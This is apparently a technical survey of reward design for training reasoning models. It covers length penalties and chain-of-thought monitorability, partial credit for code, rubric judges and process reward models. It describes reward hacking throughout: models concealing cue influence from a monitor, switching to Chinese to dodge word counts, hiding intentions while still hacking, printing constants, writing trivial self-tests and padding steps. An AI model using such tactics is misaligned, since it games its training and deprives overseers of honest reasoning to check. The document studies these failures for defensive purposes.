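On the medical cues, scores fell by 0.1 or less for most models, but with the 512-token budget they fell by more than 0.2 for all three. Qwen3-4B dropped from 0.87 to 0.62. Qwen3-8B left the cue out more often, and the monitor judged that it had ignored the cue in 40% of cued answers, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on clinical grounds in 37% of cued answers, up from 11%. A keyword search would have counted those traces as acknowledging the cue, so counting mentions can also hide a loss of monitorability.

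The drop depended more on how far a model's traces had moved from their usual length than on the length itself. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, so having enough room for an admission evidently doesn't ensure that a model will write one.

### An escape into Chinese

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability. The models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces may count a whole sentence as one word. Counting tokens instead avoids this problem, although a model may still save tokens by switching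 to whichever language its vocabulary encodes most compactly. If a model switches languages, a multilingual monitor may still be able to read the trace, but the people supervising the model may not.

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict*, predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalising traces above a fixed length. Penalising a trace's content appears to be more dangerous than penalising its length. When Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised models for traces that revealed reward hacking, the models learned to hide their intentions and continued to hack.

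### What small models and short runs can't settle

The two main experiments used models of four to eight billion parameters and trained only small adapters. The early-2026 project typically ran for 100 steps. Lee and colleagues' length-penalty runs maintained their accuracy for 400 steps before most of them collapsed, so damage to the traces could also take more than 100 steps to appear.

Both experiments also trained models on ordinary mathematics problems, where there was no hint or exploit to conceal. The length penalty could therefore affect admissions of using one only indirectly, through the models' general writing habits. If a coding agent can cheat its tests during training, the penalty applies directly to admissions of cheating, because they lengthen a trace that earns the reward. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test agents with hidden objectives, but even models with 32 billion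 parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough.

A better measure would be the share of all questions on which a hint changes the answer and the trace does not reveal the hint's influence. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, this share is 7% both before and after training, although the usual faithfulness rate rises from 30% to 53%. A developer could train a large model with and without a length penalty on tasks with planted hints and exploitable tests. The experiment should use several seeds and continue until the traces stop getting shorter, and people would need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts. If this share were higher with the penalty at equal accuracy, training for brevity would be hiding influences that the developer needs to see.

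## Does partial credit lead to full solutions or to easy points?

A program that passes 99 of 100 tests gets the same outcome reward as one that doesn't run. Partial credit gives the first program a higher reward. Developers usually base this credit on the share of tests passed, the stages of a task completed, or the items satisfied on a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). Scores for single reasoning steps and for partly correct tool calls also give partial credit.

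Partial credit is most useful when full solutions are rare. *Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to write less common programming languages, reports that only 0.09% of the Fortran programs sampled from Qwen3-4B passed their tests. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight samples contain no correct program. Partial credit can rank the failed programs, but this helps only if the higher-ranked ones are closer to a full solution.

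### Earning 0.6 by printing anything

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small model to write Python programs for competition problems. When they tested larger models on such problems, about 60% of the failures were programs that printed a wrong answer and 25% were programs that printed nothing. They therefore designed a staged score to separate these cases:

| What the program does | Score |
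|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax but crashes | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 |
| Prints something but fails every test | 0.6 |
| Passes some or all tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × share passed |

Under the staged score, a program that ignores its input and prints a constant earns 0.6 even if it fails every test. Suppose a program that attempts the full problem passes every test 30% of the time and otherwise crashes. It earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average, which is less than the constant program, and it would have to succeed more than half the time to earn more. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the constant program earns 0 and the full attempt averages 0.30.

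This threshold depends on how the ambitious program fails. If it prints wrong answers instead of crashing, each failure earns at least 0.6 and the constant has no advantage. In the mix of failures that Sijwali and Saha observed, the average failure earns about 0.49 if timeouts and memory errors count as crashes, so the program needs to succeed about 22% of the time.

Lowering the credit would reduce the problem but not remove it. If printing a constant earned 0.2 and crashing earned nothing, printing the constant would still earn more on average than attempting a full solution that succeeds less than 20% of the time and otherwise crashes.

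The SecureCodeRL results are too limited to show whether partial credit led the model to full solutions or to easy points. Sijwali and Saha tested each version on 20 problems. Before reinforcement learning, nine of the model's programs had valid syntax. The three reinforcement-learning runs produced three, five and twelve valid programs, and only the best run produced a program that passed any test. They did not train a model with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison. They also don't say how many programs printed something, so the best model could have learned to solve problems, to print or just to write valid Python.

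The reported rewards also suggest that the evaluation didn't use the staged score as described. The total reward was 0.6 times the staged score plus 0.4 times a security score, and every version got full marks for security. With nine of 20 programs valid, the original model should have averaged at least 0.45, but the paper gives 0.40, which is the contribution of the security score alone.

A staged reward can leave much less room for this exploit. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes agents that write programs to load data, train a model and test it. A program that fails before reaching any stage scores −10, and each stage reached adds 0.1. If there are five stages and a finished program scores about 1, a program that always reaches the last stage but never finishes scores −9.5. A riskier approach that either finishes or scores −10 does better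 on average if it succeeds more than about 5% of the time. The software detects the stages by searching the program's output for phrases such as "loaded data", so a program could still get the partial credit by printing those phrases without doing the work.

### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

Most of a problem's tests may be easy, even though the share of tests passed seems a fairer measure than whether a program prints something. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, examined TACO, a collection of programming problems, using programs written by Qwen3-8B. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the programs passed each one. Training increased the imbalance because the model also learned to pass the tests of medium difficulty.

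Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight based on the share ρ of the group's programs that pass it:

weight = e^(−2ρ) ÷ number of tests with a similar pass rate

The numerator gives hard tests more weight. The denominator, which the software estimates with a smooth curve, stops a large set of similar tests from dominating through sheer number. In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests that 95% of programs pass and ten hard tests that 20% pass:

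| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 0 | 0 |
| Plain pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Only VeRPO's weights favour program B. Whether they should is debatable, because B fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes.

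Another example in the VeRPO paper supports the method better. Two programs each pass 90 of 100 easy tests, and one of them also passes the only hard test. The average program passes 95 easy tests. If the reward is the pass rate, both programs score below the group's mean, so the optimiser makes both less likely. VeRPO gives the program that passed the hard test an advantage of +0.53 and the other one −0.14.

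VeRPO adds this partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the main experiments, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. The table shows its accuracy on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, standard GRPO | 31.6% |
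| Plain pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.2% |
| VeRPO's weights alone | 37.6% |
| VeRPO without its partial credit | 34.7% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4% |

Full VeRPO beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points, but partial credit accounts for only part of that gain. VeRPO's all-or-nothing reward also favours solutions that take fewer attempts. Without any partial credit, VeRPO still scored 34.7%, so 5.7 points is a fairer estimate of what partial credit adds. Replacing VeRPO's weights with the plain pass rate gave between 35% and 36%, barely better than no partial credit.

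The weights also reduced the share of groups without a training signal from 60–70% to below 25% for most of training. The plain pass rate also left fewer such groups than the all-or-nothing reward, but it lowered accuracy when used alone. VeRPO's average gain over GRPO on six benchmarks was just 1.26 points when the model had one attempt per problem.

### The case for all or nothing

Luo, Tan and colleagues took the opposite approach when they trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model released in 2025. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test used to score it. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* explains that they avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking. If the reward depended on the share of tests passed, for instance, a program could earn credit by recognising the sample inputs in the problem statement and printing the known answers,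 or by handling only the simplest cases, such as an empty list.

For problems with many tests, DeepCoder's developers used the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. This removes the surplus of easy tests. However, errors in the tests matter more when the reward is all-or-nothing. If one test in a hundred is faulty, a correct program still passes 99% of them but receives no reward. Luo and colleagues therefore kept only problems whose official solutions passed every test.

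DeepCoder, which was trained without partial credit, scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. A model can therefore improve considerably without partial credit, but this result doesn't show that partial credit would have made DeepCoder worse.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, changing only the reward. They trained three models for 768 steps each, with 16 rollouts per problem. They repeated the test on one model with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the share of test problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

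| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

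With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first when trained on the pass rate than on the all-or-nothing reward, but this advantage disappeared. In all four pairs, the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward did better when given 16 attempts, even though a reward meant to open up unsolved problems should do best there. On the training problems, the DeepSeek model trained on the pass rate solved 45 that the all-or-nothing version missed, and missed 52 that the all-or-nothing version solved.

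Li and colleagues explain that a program's pass rate is a poor guide to how close it is to being correct. A brute-force program may pass every test except those with large inputs, but fixing it would require a different algorithm. A program with a sound algorithm and one small bug may fail almost every test. The updates from different partial successes also tend to cancel out when no program in a group passes all the tests.

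Li and colleagues found that giving harder tests more weight didn't help. They also saw no benefit from rewarding the pass rate for the first 256 steps and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 40.6% on one attempt and 57.8% on 16. These results don't rule out VeRPO's gains, since they didn't test its exact weights or give their models several attempts with feedback.

To settle the question for code, a developer would need to use problems that the original model never solves in, say, 128 attempts. The developer could train separate copies of the model on these problems with an all-or-nothing reward, a plain pass rate or VeRPO's weights, using the same algorithm, the same computing time and several seeds for each. The runs should continue until accuracy levels off, because an early lead can fade. Partial credit would be leading to full solutions if the copies trained with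 it fully solved more of these problems on hidden tests than the all-or-nothing copies did, and to easy points if they only passed a larger share of the tests.

### When the model writes its own tests

A model can also earn easy points if it chooses the tests. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *MONA* (2025), using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming task. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the task. The first model then wrote the program and received a reward equal to the fraction of those tests that the program passed.

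Suppose a model writes ten simple tests or ten demanding ones, and all are correct, so each set earns a reward of 1. If its program passes all the simple tests but only 60% of the demanding ones, the total reward is 2 with the simple set and 1.6 with the demanding set. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with that total, so it favours simple tests. The model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which a program can pass by returning a constant. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate high-quality tests.

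MONA removes this incentive by training each step only on its own score. Writing simple tests raises only the score of the later step, so training no longer rewards it. Across ten training runs per method, models trained this way received less reward than those trained the ordinary way but wrote better programs.

Switching to an all-or-nothing reward wouldn't have fixed the problem, since a program that returns a constant passes all of these tests. Under MONA, a model can still copy the expected outputs into its program, because that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues designed the task to allow the exploit, and prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Their experiment therefore shows that models can learn the exploit, but not how often they would in ordinary training.

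### Rubrics that reward saying more

An answer to a medical question has no test suite, so developers often have a language model judge it against a rubric. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. All-or-nothing rewards are rarely practical because few answers meet every criterion on a long list.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one. To detect false credit, they had three leading models check every criterion that the judge newly accepted during training. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects.

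Many of these errors were a kind of partial credit. In about a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. Splitting such criteria in two would at least make the reward reflect what the answer contained.

Training with a better judge solved only part of the problem. The three leading models compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original. They rated the trained model better on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the original better on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

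The rubrics may explain this, since 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checking facts or avoiding faults. A model could raise its score by adding claims, and its answers did become longer and contain more errors. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link as a correlation. They trained only once per setting and used language models as evaluators.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the judge give a bonus of 0.5 to responses with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, to see when a model would exploit it. The model learned to do so in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when good answers already had the feature. In the other two settings, the feature may have been too rare for the model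 to learn that it brought a bonus.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two defences. One drops a random part of the rubric at each training step, and the other repairs flawed criteria before training begins. Random dropping makes it harder to tailor answers to a fixed list, but it can't penalise errors that no criterion covers. Repairing the rubric could penalise them if it adds criteria for accuracy and brevity.

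### Listing several answers, or giving none

A model can also collect partial credit by hedging. If the verifier accepts any response that contains the correct answer, the model can list every candidate it has considered. A score based on word overlap, such as the F1 score in Verma's smooth gate, reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose the correct answer is one word and the model lists two candidates, one of them right. Half of its words are correct and they cover the whole reference answer, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. A single guess scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so it has a higher average score only when the model is more than 67% sure of it. A verifier that accepts exactly one final answer avoids the problem.

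Some hedging is worth encouraging, because a user may prefer "I don't know" to a confident mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.3. Answering then earns more on average than abstaining only if the model has more than a 30% chance of being right. But this reward also favors abstaining on a problem the model solves 10% of the time, so the model loses practice that might have raised its success rate.

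Partial credit for abstaining can teach a model to decline hard problems. GRPO makes this worse because, when no rollout in a group is correct, its normalisation gives abstaining the same advantage whether the credit is 0.01 or 0.3. A developer could withhold the credit until accuracy levels off, so that the model practises hard problems before it learns to decline them.

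## What do step-level rewards add to outcome rewards?

An outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a mistake in the tenth step can also make the nine correct steps before it less likely. A step-level reward scores each step separately, so the optimiser can make the first nine steps more likely and the tenth less likely. Step-level rewards can also rank the rollouts in a group where every answer is wrong.

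Developers hope that step scores will make a model learn faster, reach higher accuracy and reason more soundly. But a model could learn faster and still level off at the same accuracy, or give the same answers with better reasoning. Even so, papers often treat evidence for one of these benefits as evidence for the others.

### How a step gets its score

The most direct way to label steps is to ask people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a school arithmetic problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. The steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions.

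Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built a much larger set, PRM800K, in 2023. They used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which predicts whether each step is correct, and used it to pick the best of several sampled solutions. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error, so the labels don't cover the steps after it. This is a drawback for newer models that often notice and repair mistakes.

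Math-Shepherd (2024) replaces the annotators with sampling. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times and checks the final answers. The step's value is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Setlur and colleagues (2024) instead score the change in value from one step to the next. The table shows an invented solution whose first mistake is in step 3, with eight continuations from each point.

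| Continue from | Right answers out of 8 | Value | Change in value | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 4 | 0.50 | | |
| Step 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | Correct |
| Step 2 | 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | Correct |
| Step 3 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 | Incorrect |
| Step 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | Incorrect |

Step 4 did no harm, but its value is low because of the damage done by step 3. Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule has the same effect. The change in value, by contrast, penalises only step 3. It also distinguishes step 2, which helped, from step 1, which was correct but made no difference.

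Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success from a given step. If the true chance is one-half, the standard error is 0.18, so a change of one success in eight could easily be luck. Halving that error takes 32 continuations per step. Even with eight per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 extra continuations, so developers often collect these estimates in advance and train a process reward model (PRM) to predict them.

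A step's value is also different from its correctness. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a logically correct step does not necessarily make the right answer more likely. A wrong step can have a high value if the model usually recovers from it, so a reward based on value may not penalize mistakes that a human annotator would mark.

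The remaining method needs no step labels at all. The developer trains a language model on whole solutions marked right or wrong, and compares the probability it gives to each step with the probability under a fixed reference model:

step score = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

If the scaling constant β is 0.05, a step that is three times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model scores +0.055, and one that is half as likely scores −0.035. The step scores add up to the same scaled log ratio for the whole solution. Training raises this total for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, so each step's score is its contribution to the predicted outcome.

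*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports training such a scorer on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Adding step labels brought no further improvement in how well the scorer chose among finished solutions, but a scorer that chooses well may not provide a good training reward.

### Do models learn faster?

PRIME, a method from 2025, uses these implied scores in reinforcement learning. According to Hugging Face's *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, the step scorer and the model being trained start as copies of the same network. After each batch of rollouts, the verifier checks the answers, the scorer updates on those results, and the trainer combines both kinds of reward. The scorer keeps learning from the model's current output without new human labels. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that PRIME compares each rollout with the average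 of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the amplification that GRPO causes in tied groups.

The PRIME paper describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both step and outcome rewards after a short supervised stage. It reports 2.5 times the sample efficiency of outcome rewards alone and 6.9% better results on challenging mathematics problems. It also reports an average improvement of 16.7% over the supervised model, but that figure includes any gain the outcome reward would have produced without step scores.

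PRIME's 2.5-fold saving in samples is a smaller saving in time, because each training step also has to run and update a second network. If that made a step take 25% longer, for example, the saving in time would be twofold. A full comparison would also include the cost of labels, where PRIME has an advantage over methods that depend on annotators or sampled continuations.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) claim in *TDRM* that their PRM, combined with an answer check, lets a model trained on 2,500 problems match others trained on 50,100. Their results suggest that the step scores account for little of this. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the earlier method averaged 30.2% on five benchmarks after training on the larger set. With the smaller set, the answer check alone averaged 35.8%, and adding the PRM raised this to 36.6%.

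A fair test of speed would plot accuracy on new problems against total compute, including the compute used to train and run the scorer, and would continue until both models stop improving. Partial credit for passing tests also gave one of Li and colleagues' coding models an early lead, which later disappeared.

### Do they end up more accurate?

Uesato and colleagues found little difference between process-based and outcome-based training in the first comparison on ordinary-language problems. On GSM8K, a 70-billion-parameter model's majority vote over 96 attempts was wrong on 23.5% of problems after training on final answers, compared with 22.3% after training on human-written solutions. However, the process-based training in that comparison consisted of imitating those solutions and used no step rewards.

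Zhang and colleagues tested a PRM as a reward on several models. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the same 2,500 problems.

| Model | Untrained | PRM alone | Answer check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2% | 2.5% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.1% | 35.1% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
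| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.5% | 45.6% | 44.9% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.2% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 49.7% |
| GLM4-9B | 36.8% | 37.8% | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 73.7% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 76.7% |

The two weakest models collapsed when trained with a PRM instead of the answer check. Adding step scores to the answer check improved every model, by 0.1 to 6.5 points. The PRM-only runs used a conventional PRM, while the combined runs used the paper's own.

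Most of these gains are too small to trust on tests of this size. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the 2.7-point improvement came from solving four more problems on the 2024 AIME. The gain for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is more convincing because accuracy rose on all five benchmarks.

In Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm, the trainer combines the PRM's score for the second-to-last step with the answer check and applies the result to the whole rollout, so every token still gets the same advantage. The experiment shows that a PRM's score for a solution can add something to the answer check, but it doesn't test whether crediting individual steps helps.

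Gan and colleagues designed a scorer for reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers. For each step, it estimates the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning and the chance that it repairs faulty reasoning:

chance of being sound now = chance before × (1 − break) + (1 − chance before) × repair

Suppose the reasoning has a 0.9 chance of being sound, and the next step has a break probability of 0.5 and a repair probability of 0.1. The chance that the reasoning is sound drops to 0.46. If the model then corrects itself in a step with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, the chance rises to 0.87. Labeling every step after the first mistake as wrong would miss this recovery.

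Gan and colleagues trained the same model on 8,000 problems with each of seven step scorers. Following *VeriGate*, they used step scores only when every rollout for a problem failed, and outcome rewards otherwise. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 59.2% before training and 63.0% after GRPO with outcome rewards alone. With the step scorers, it ranged from 59.0% to 65.4%, and only their own scorer was clearly better than plain GRPO.

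The worst result came from a PRM trained on human step labels, which left the model slightly less accurate than before training. Yet the same kind of PRM raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 69.1% when used to choose among finished answers. Across the literature, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, PRMs often help to select or search for solutions, but their benefit in reinforcement learning is less clear, partly because a model in training can learn to exploit their errors.

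Training with Gan and colleagues' scorer raised accuracy on AIME to 38.9%, from 23.3% with plain GRPO. Average accuracy on the other five benchmarks was almost the same, at 70.7% against 70.9% for GRPO. A benefit confined to the hardest test would make sense, because step scores that apply only when every rollout fails should matter most on hard problems. But AIME is a small test, so the result needs repeating.

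Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report a much larger effect without using a PRM. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, whose reference solutions list the intermediate calculations. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched one of these calculations, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

| Weight on steps / final answer | Accuracy |
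|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 / 1 | 53.8% |

The ten-point lead is large for 1,319 test questions, but the two rewards use different information. The step reward draws on full worked solutions, and the last calculation in a solution is normally the answer, so a "steps only" reward still gives credit for a correct answer. A comparison with a model trained only to imitate the worked solutions would show whether reinforcement learning on steps adds anything beyond imitation. The dip at a weight of 0.1 is also hard to explain if step rewards help steadily.

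Matching steps to a reference solution works for school arithmetic, where most solutions use similar steps, but it can penalize a valid alternative. If the reference calculates 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 × 9 = 27, a model that calculates 3 × 4 = 12, 3 × 5 = 15 and 12 + 15 = 27 matches the reference on only one of its three results.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, had no success with step rewards. Their models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, had to solve chains of equations or logical rules, or recognise that a question had no answer. They divided traces into steps by sentence, line and explicit tags, and scored them using a judge model, matches with intermediate values and the model's uncertainty. They also tried several ways of combining these scores with the outcome reward. No design provided a useful signal for any model on either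 task.

The paper gives no figures for these runs, so we can't tell whether any design came close. Step rewards do seem like they should help on these tasks. On the equations, all three models trained with plain GRPO answered "Unknown" every time, which was right for half the questions. Adding one correct worked solution to each group of rollouts raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.0% to 99.3%. When a model can't find a correct solution itself, showing it one may work better than scoring the steps of its failed attempts.

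These recent experiments used models of at most nine billion parameters where the size is known, so they are weak evidence about the largest reasoning models. To test whether step scores raise final accuracy, a developer could train three copies of a larger model: one with outcome rewards, one with added step scores, and one with the same step scores shuffled among the steps of each rollout. Shuffling keeps the total score but removes the information about which steps were good. If training with the real scores gives higher accuracy than training with the shuffled ones, over several seeds and a few hundred hard problems, crediting the right steps must have helped.

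### Do they reason more soundly?

Uesato and colleagues had annotators look for mistakes in solutions with correct final answers. The trace error is the share of these solutions with at least one faulty step. For the results in the table, a reward model chose each answer from 96 attempts. The models started either from a few worked examples in the prompt or from training on human-written solutions.

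| Starting point | Reinforcement learning | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A few examples | Reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | None | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

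The contrast between 12.4% and 3.8%, which researchers often cite as the case for process supervision, is between two models that differed in their starting point as well as their reward. Among the models that began with human solutions, trace error hardly depended on the reward, and the reward model trained only on outcomes did as well as the PRM. The human solutions are themselves a kind of process supervision, so the experiment supports teaching good steps but doesn't show that a step reward is the way to do it.

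The reward model trained on outcomes did well because it had learned something about which steps were correct. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Fan and colleagues' judges later learned similarly to find faulty steps from verdicts on whole solutions. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to GSM8K, where it is hard to get the right answer through wrong reasoning. Their measure of trace error is also noisy. The 3.8% figure falls to 0.5% if both annotators must agree on an error and rises to 7.1% if one is enough.

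Palandye and colleagues found that a model can be more accurate while its reasoning is less sound. The model trained only on step rewards was the most accurate, but just 22% of its traces on 45 questions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome reward and 60% for a mix with a weight of 0.9 on steps. Its traces also strayed furthest from the reference length and often contradicted themselves. The step reward matched calculations one at a time and apparently did not require them to fit together. Palandye and colleagues claim in their abstract that step rewards improved the traces, but this model's traces were less often well formed than those of the model trained on the outcome reward.

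In a good test of soundness, specialists would grade the traces without knowing which reward produced them. They would compare solutions to problems that both models answered correctly, because otherwise the more accurate model would also be graded on harder problems. They would also look for skipped work as well as wrong steps, since Ren and colleagues found that a shortcut can consist entirely of correct statements.

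### When the steps are the result

A verifier can grade a numerical problem by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one, without checking the reasoning. A proof has no short final answer to compare, and the problem usually states the conclusion, so a model can copy it after an invalid argument.

The model can instead write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program can check every inference. The outcome reward is then as simple as it is for code. But the model has to work in that language, and someone has to translate the problem into it correctly.

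The other way is to train a grader for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. DeepSeek did this in 2025 for DeepSeekMath-V2. Its grader gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is broadly sound with minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. These grades serve as rewards for the model that writes the proofs. A grader can give the right grade but report faults that don't exist, so DeepSeek added a check on whether the reported faults were real.

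Such a grade is a single score for the whole proof, like an outcome reward, but it depends on the quality of the steps. If the grader averages the step scores, a proof with nine steps that score 1 and one that scores 0.1 gets 0.91, although it may be worthless. The lowest score, 0.1, is a better guide. But even the lowest score can be high when every statement is true and the proof leaves out a case, so the grader has to judge the argument as a whole as well as its steps.

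For proofs, then, sounder reasoning and higher accuracy are the same goal, and the open question is how far to trust the grader. Expert mathematicians could settle this by grading a sample of proofs from several points in training. If their marks rise along with the grader's, the model is learning to prove things rather than just to write proofs that the grader accepts.

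## How step scores are gamed, and what resists it

A trainer can turn the step scores from a process reward model (PRM) into credit by adding them up, averaging them or taking the lowest one. This choice largely determines how the model being trained can raise its reward without solving the problem.

### Padding and saying little

Suppose a model writes two sound steps and then makes a mistake, and the PRM gives the three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The model could add ten filler steps, such as restatements of earlier results, that score 0.8 each. Or it could skip the problem and write one harmless sentence that scores 0.95.

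| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, the last one wrong | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus ten filler steps | 10.0 | 0.77 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| One harmless sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Filler multiplies the sum by five, so summing step scores rewards padding. Filler can't raise the minimum above 0.2, but using the minimum rewards saying little. The harmless sentence has the highest minimum, and would even beat a correct solution of twelve steps that score 0.9 each. The product favours short responses even more strongly, since it would give that correct solution only 0.28.

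An early example of gaming was padding, in which a model adds empty steps to collect more reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using an outcome reward plus the sum of a PRM's step scores (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, 2024). The model ended up less accurate than one trained on the outcome reward alone, and its responses grew much longer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." (scored 0.98) and "Solve." (0.93), then continued with single words and emoji. Because the scores were summed, even the step "nothing", which scored 0.13, added to the total return of 146.42.

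Researchers proposed two ways to stop models from raising their reward with filler steps. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets anything above zero to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, steps that score 0.9 or 0.8 get 0 and a mistaken step that scores 0.2 gets −0.3, so adding filler no longer increases the total. The second rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. When these differences are added up, the scores in between cancel, so the total stays within a fixed range however many steps the model writes. Both methods stabilised training in tests on models of up to seven billion parameters. They still need to be combined with an outcome reward, because clipping gives a harmless sentence 0, the same as a flawless solution.

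### Credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept the PRM and changed the credit rule. In their method, PURE, a step gets the lowest score from that point to the end of the solution. Steps after the worst one get 0. In the padded example, the two rules give:

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
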